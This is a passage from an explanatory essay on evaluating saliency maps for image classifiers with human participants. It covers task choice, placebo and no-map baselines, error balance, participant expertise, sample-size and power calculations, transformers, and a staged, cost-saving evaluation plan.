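The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different outcomes for different conditions. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in one condition is counted under both benefit and harm. The percentages also don't reflect the size of an effect. Müller deliberately kept weak studies in the review, and only 53% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The counts can't establish whether maps help, but they show that results vary a lot. Müller looked for reasons for the variation in the task, the classifier, the saliency method, the pictures, the people and the comparison group. Each of these affects how researchers should design a test.

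### A task that could refute the claim

Whether saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. Maps often helped with tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its answer or looking for a bias, but rarely with tasks about the picture, such as naming the bird in it. Müller found the most consistent benefits in the search for biases, although some of that evidence comes from studies that lacked a comparison group without maps, such as the first experiment with dog classifiers.

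Maps did help people with some picture tasks. In studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos, people learned to distinguish very similar classes with maps as feedback and did better in a later test. Puri and colleagues gave experienced chess players maps of the board. One kind of map helped the players choose moves, but two others made their choices worse because those maps marked too few or too many positions.

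Müller proposes that maps help when success depends on knowing where to look. This fits older research on visual inspection, in which highlighting the right place reliably helps people find a target. But Müller sorted the tasks after seeing the results, so the explanation could fit these studies better than new ones. Müller suggests testing it with tasks that look alike but make different demands on people. Studies of target detection would have been a good first test, but Müller had to exclude them because they did not separate the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer.

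Researchers should therefore start from a specific claim and choose a task that could prove it wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for papers includes whether any experiment could refute the main claim. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) help to narrow the choice of task in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, which examined 32 papers and found that every quantitative test of understanding measured one of three things: whether people know the true label, the model's output, or when the model is wrong. The three are easy to confuse. If there are only two classes, a person who sees the output and knows it is wrong also knows the true label, but if there are 1,000, she has only ruled out one.

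The five claims described at the start need different tests.

| Claim | Task | Comparison | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can predict the classifier | Study examples with maps, then predict answers for new pictures without maps | No maps; placebo maps | More correct predictions than either group and than the best constant answer |
| People can tell right answers from wrong ones | Accept or reject each answer with its map visible | Answer and confidence score alone; placebo maps | A wider gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted |
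| People can find faults | Examine sound and faulty classifiers without a hint, and name any fault | The same pictures and answers without maps | More faults correctly named, without more false alarms |
| People trust the classifier to the right degree | Choose repeatedly between the classifier's answer and their own | The same answers without maps; placebo maps | More reliance where the classifier is better, less where it is worse |
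| People make better decisions | Intended users make the real decision | The classifier's answer without a map; the classifier alone | Better decisions than in either comparison |

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that maps shown during a test could give away the answer, so they have to be removed when testing the first claim. They should stay visible when testing the second, since a user checking an answer would have the map in front of her.

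The last claim also needs a comparison with the classifier working alone. In the studies that Müller reviewed, people with maps usually did no better than the classifier. If maps raise people's accuracy from 82% to 85% but the classifier is right 90% of the time, the sensible decision may still be to use the classifier alone.

Several popular tasks don't appear in the table because they test none of the five claims. These include ratings of satisfaction and trust, and the quiz that Prabhakaran and colleagues used for MorphoSHAP. Their 43 participants saw a map beside a copy of the picture showing only the marked parts, and had to say which of four classes the picture showed or choose "Not sure". The researchers made the comparison fair by ensuring that no method revealed more of the picture than MorphoSHAP did. But the quiz measures whether a person can recognise an object from the parts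 that a method selects. A map could do well by selecting the most recognisable parts, whether or not the classifier used them.

This also helps explain why some researchers think the choice of saliency method matters a great deal. Müller found that it mattered most in quizzes of this kind, and much less in tasks closer to real use. Even badly distorted maps usually did not lower people's performance. People may be able to cope with poor maps, or they may have had little use for any maps in many of the tasks. Researchers should therefore show that a map helps at all before they rank methods.

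### What the maps have to beat

The result also depended on what each study used for comparison. The weakest comparison in Müller's review was chance, either random guessing or randomly selected parts of the picture. No study that compared people's scores with random guessing found that people with maps beat it in every condition.

A user evaluation needs at least a no-map baseline, but participants who see no map may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Geng and colleagues told all participants that the goal was to predict an AI model by studying its explanations, then told those who saw no explanation that they were in the control group and should try their best. Participants who know they lack the main aid may give up sooner or try harder to compensate. If everyone sees a coloured map, participants can't tell which group they are in.

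*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyzes Lai and Tan's experiment on invented hotel reviews and shows how much a placebo can matter. Highlighting the words that mattered to the classifier improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words, the placebo, improved it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the placebo, researchers could have credited the explanation with all 10 points, even though most of the benefit did not depend on which words were highlighted.

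A placebo map should match the real one in colour, smoothness and the size of the marked area, and it should mark a plausible part of the image. If it marks an empty corner of the sky, people may notice and ignore it, which would make the comparison too easy for the real map. A map that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier is a harder test, and one such map did about as well as Grad-CAM on ImageNet. A map of the areas that people have marked as important is harder still, and some studies in Müller's review used these areas.

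If the claim is that saliency maps help users decide whether to accept a classifier's answers, the comparison group should see the confidence score the classifier already produces. According to Müller, adding maps to scores helped in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally did harm. Cau and colleagues found that maps led people to agree more with the AI's low-confidence answers and less with its high-confidence ones. A map with that effect would need another benefit to offset it.

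People's scores should also be compared with a baseline that requires no participants. Guo and colleagues define it as the best expected score of someone who knows how often each outcome occurs but sees nothing about the individual case. For an output prediction task, this is the best score possible from giving the same answer every time, which was 71% in the VGG-16 experiment. Guo and colleagues treat scores below this baseline as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the proportions could raise their scores. A good remedy is to tell all groups the proportions before the test, so that any remaining benefit from the maps can't come from a better guess about how often the network outputs "horse".

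Comparisons with other kinds of explanation need similar care. Saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other explanations, but Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method. A fair comparison would test each kind of explanation on a task that its users might face, with equal practice and equally careful presentation.

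### Right answers and wrong ones

An average score can hide opposite effects. Müller found that maps helped with tasks about the classifier mostly when the classifier was wrong, but helped with tasks about the picture only when the classifier was right. A study in which the classifier is mostly right would therefore tend to favour maps in tasks about the picture and count against them in tasks about the classifier.

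Suppose a map raises the share of right answers that people accept from 85% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 50%. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 72.5% to 70%, even though the map changes both acceptance rates by the same amounts. Researchers should report the two rates separately so that readers can work out the result for a classifier with a different error rate.

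Where a network gives a yes-or-no answer for each class, a prediction test should also contain equal numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. A participant who always predicts "yes" is then right about the true and false positives, one who always predicts "no" is right about the true and false negatives, and one who assumes that the network never errs is right about the true positives and true negatives. Each of these strategies scores 50%, so a higher score requires some knowledge of when the network errs. Alqaraawi and colleagues ask future studies to include the true negatives that theirs lacked.

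A user evaluation should also report results for false positives and false negatives separately. Müller notes that user studies have rarely distinguished the two, although research on visual cues suggests that they affect people very differently.

In a balanced test the network is wrong half the time, which would be alarming in a real product, and participants may become suspicious of all its answers. Such a test can therefore show whether people understand the network, but not how well they would perform with it at work. Estimating that requires a realistic error rate and enough pictures to include a useful number of errors. If the network misclassifies about 5% of pictures, a participant who checks 40 will see only about two mistakes.

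### Pictures and people

Most of the studies in Müller's review used general collections such as ImageNet, and few examined how the kind of picture affects the result. Results from those few suggest that maps work better when the class depends on a single object in one place than when it depends on how several objects are arranged or on the scene as a whole. Researchers who test only clear pictures of single objects will therefore probably overestimate how useful the maps are for street scenes.

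Random selection is the best protection against choosing pictures that make a method look good. Prabhakaran and colleagues drew 150 classes at random and one picture from each. Bilgiç and colleagues randomly selected 50 pictures, but only from those with at least two objects. Restricting the sample this way is fine if the claim is restricted to the same kind of picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose pictures with middling scores, so the benefit they measured applies to such pictures and might be smaller across all the pictures the network processes.

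Information about participants is even more limited. At least 62% of the studies used lay people, and another 16% did not describe their participants. Only 9% used experts in the subject of the pictures, and 6% used AI experts. Müller found only one study, by Famiglini and colleagues, that examined whether subject expertise changes the effect of maps. More experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps, while less experienced ones did better with ordinary colours than with red and blue indicating whether there was a fracture. If the best map varies among radiologists, results from lay people are a weak guide to what radiologists need.

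Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why participants' knowledge matters. An explanation derived from a model contains information about the model, so it can help anyone understand the model's output. To infer the true label or spot the model's mistakes, people also need their own knowledge of the task. For example, a map that marks a dark area on a prostate scan can help people judge whether the model is right only if they know where the prostate is and that darkness there can indicate a tumour. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people agreed with the model more often when they could not use the knowledge they would normally draw on, because the researchers had removed it. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions.

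The right participants depend on the claim being tested. Lay people are suitable for testing whether maps help someone predict how a network labels cats and horses, or whether people can tell what object a map points to, as in Bilgiç and colleagues' study. Testing whether maps help doctors notice a wrong diagnosis requires participants with medical knowledge, because lay people can't recognize a misplaced mark.

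### How many people and how many pictures

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would make the maps worth having. Otherwise they can call any statistically significant difference a success, however small. The threshold could come from a simpler aid. For example, in one experiment, showing people three similar training pictures raised their accuracy on ImageNet by about four percentage points. A team whose maps compete with that aid might decide that a gain of less than four points is not worth the extra screen space.

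The threshold then determines the number of participants. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

Here n is the number of people per group and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. The value 1.96 sets the conventional 5% limit for significance, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. Alqaraawi and colleagues measured a difference of 5.6 points, with standard deviations of 11.0 and 10.8. Taking 10.9 for both groups,

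n = 2 × 7.84 × (10.9 / 5.6)² ≈ 60

The study had 64 participants, about 32 on each side of the comparison. The standard error of the difference is therefore 10.9 × √(2/32) ≈ 2.7 points, and a measured difference must be at least 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true benefit is 5.6 points, the study had about a 54% chance of detecting it.

| True difference | People per group for 80% power | Power with 32 per group |
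|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 210 | 20% |
| 5.6 points | about 60 | 54% |
| 10 points | about 20 | 96% |

Because this experiment has low power, almost half of the teams that repeated it would report no effect even if the maps really did add 5.6 points. Some of the null effects in Müller's review may therefore be real benefits that small studies missed. Small studies can also exaggerate a benefit, because only a large measured difference reaches significance. If the true benefit were 3 points, every significant result in the maps' favour from groups of 32 would overstate it by more than two points. Researchers planning a follow-up should choose a sample size that can detect the smallest useful effect, because 5.6 points may be too optimistic.

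Adding a placebo group means the study needs more participants. To show that the maps matter, the study has to find that people who see them do better than both the placebo group and the group with no maps. If the true advantage over each is 5.6 points, a study with three groups of 60 has about a 69% chance of finding both differences significant. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 75 people per group, or 225 in total.

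Asking each person more questions would reduce the required group sizes. Each participant made only 14 predictions, and at the success rates Alqaraawi and colleagues report, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. The observed standard deviation was no higher, at 10.9, so there is no sign that some participants were much better at the task than others. Doubling the number of pictures to 28 should therefore cut the standard deviation to about 7.7 and the required group size from 60 to about 30. However, this would take more time, and the sessions were already meant to last up to 40 minutes.

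Everyone in the experiment saw the same 14 pictures, so adding participants would only give a more exact answer for those 14. Adding pictures would give a better estimate of how much the maps help on pictures in general. Suppose the benefit of the maps varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 14 randomly chosen pictures then has a standard error of 15 / √14 ≈ 4 points, even with a million participants. With 56 pictures, it would be about 2 points. Researchers can use more pictures without lengthening the sessions by drawing a different set for each person from a large pool. The analysis then has to treat both people and pictures as samples.

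Researchers should also name one main outcome in advance. A study that compares ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the maps have no effect. This is another reason to give little weight to the 26 studies that reported a benefit on at least one outcome.

A study's conclusion depends on where its confidence interval lies relative to the smallest useful effect. If the whole interval is above that threshold, the maps are useful for the task tested. If the whole interval is below it, they are not, and the null result is informative. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of four points, the VGG-16 experiment is inconclusive, because its interval runs from about 0.1 to 11 points.

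### A classifier as complex as a CNN in use

Alqaraawi and colleagues did not define what makes a model comparable in complexity to a CNN. The number of weights is a poor measure. A CNN may have millions of weights, but if it separates wolves from huskies by looking for snow, a person needs only one rule to predict it. A better definition concerns what a person would have to work out. By that standard, a classifier is comparable to a CNN in use if it has four properties:

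- It learns its own features from pixels, so its inputs have no names.
- It distinguishes many classes. With only two, any evidence against one is evidence for the other, and a person who has ruled out "wolf" knows the answer.
- Its cues interact, so nobody can learn a fixed weight for each one.
- Its errors come from ordinary training. Researchers deliberately manipulated the model or the data in almost a quarter of the studies that Müller reviewed, and a planted cue often decides nearly every answer.

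Researchers can check the last two properties by looking for a simple rule that reproduces the classifier's answers. If "snow means wolf" predicts 95% of those answers on new pictures, then an experiment with that classifier tests how well people understand a simple model, however many layers it has. Such an experiment can show that people can read a saliency map, but it gives little evidence about whether they could predict a network whose behaviour has no short description.

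The apartment-price model has none of the four properties. VGG-16 with 20 classes and ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes should have all of them, even when participants answer a simpler question, such as whether the network will report a cat. But Alqaraawi and colleagues stopped training their network early, so it probably made more errors, and perhaps different ones, than a network in use would.

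Many newer classifiers are vision transformers rather than CNNs. These split the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and each layer can combine information from all of them. Most studies in Müller's review used versions of the CNNs ResNet, VGG or Inception, while 13% used other models and 15% did not name theirs. Müller gives no separate results for transformers, so whether findings on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 apply to them is largely untested.

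Findings that depend on the map format or on human attention should carry over fairly well to transformers. A transformer's map also shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and a person who accepts an answer because the map marks the right animal will probably do so whichever network produced it. The evidence that people over-rely on plausible maps is therefore a reasonable warning for transformers too.

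Findings about particular methods carry over less well to transformers. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, which many transformers don't use, and Grad-CAM requires the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Both methods need adapting, and the adapted versions may behave differently. Occlusion, RISE and LIME use only the model's scores, so they run on a transformer without changes, but a transformer's errors and its response to covered patches may not resemble a CNN's. A benefit found with ResNet-50 is a good reason to repeat the test with a transformer, but the second test is still necessary.

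A direct comparison would use the same pictures and tasks throughout and randomly assign each person to one of the two networks, with or without maps. It would be expensive because it would need many participants. If maps added 5.6 points for the CNN and nothing for the transformer, detecting that difference would take about 120 people in each of the four groups, assuming scores varied as much as before.

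### A staged answer to the cost

One objection is that nobody can run such trials for every method. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid about £12 per participant, including the bonus. At that rate, three groups of 75 would cost £2,700 for one method on one classifier. Separate trials of ten methods on three classifiers would need 6,750 people and cost £81,000, excluding researchers' time. New methods would appear faster than the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a related objection, that quick work on methods can give practitioners useful insights long before slower foundational work produces results. They reply that carefully developed principles can prevent wasted effort on dead ends.

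Part of the cost comes from duplication. If all ten methods shared one no-map group and one placebo group for each classifier, 2,700 people would be enough. The researchers would have to recruit everyone at the same time and assign them at random, and they would need somewhat larger groups to allow for the many comparisons. Teams could also share tasks and pictures. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), researchers often reuse questionable study designs, and their findings are hard to compare. A common protocol would help with comparison, but only if someone checked it first, because every team would repeat any mistake in it.

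Most of the saving would come from testing a method in stages and stopping if it fails. The first stage can be randomisation and deletion tests, which a program can run alone. A map that plainly fails them doesn't need to be tested with participants.

In the second stage, before testing the map, researchers give a small group the pictures and the classifier's answers without any explanation to see how much room for improvement is left. Guo and colleagues show the value of this with an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Without explanations, people's decisions already reflected nearly all the useful information in most of the explanations. Adding the explanations changed people's accuracy by no more than two points in either direction, which Guo and colleagues say a pilot could have predicted. People did poorly on the hotel reviews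 without help, so there was much more room for improvement.

In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues replaced the participants at this stage with a language model, which judged from an explanation whether a text classifier had learned from toxic comments. This may be an inexpensive way to find out whether an explanation contains enough information to solve a task. It can't show how people would use the information, because people, unlike a language model, may get bored, skip the instructions or trust a picture because it is colourful.

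Researchers would wait until the third stage to run a full trial with a no-map baseline and a placebo map, using lay participants if the pictures are familiar. In the fourth stage, the intended users would test the few methods that passed, making real decisions over weeks rather than minutes. Pičulin and colleagues found that most existing user studies are far from those conditions, which is understandable at an early stage but a serious weakness in a paper that claims to help doctors.

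To reduce the work in later rounds of evaluation, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest choosing a specific task, such as finding mislabelled pictures, and testing whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do it with different maps. If it does, teams could use the metric to screen new methods for that task. So far, metrics have mostly failed to predict people's performance, but researchers have usually tested general metrics rather than ones designed for a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues think such metrics should complement studies with people, not replace them.

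Testing saliency maps with lay people first risks eliminating useful ones, because a detailed map that means nothing to lay people might be just what an experienced radiologist needs. Teams whose users bring special knowledge to the task should skip the lay trial and start with a small study of those users. Such a study will have low statistical power, so they should use it to find serious problems rather than to claim a benefit.

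Teams can also publish before completing every stage. A team that has finished only the first can reasonably claim that its maps depend on the classifier and that the marked pixels affect the score. It needs the third stage to claim that the maps help people predict what the classifier will do, and the fourth to claim that they help doctors.
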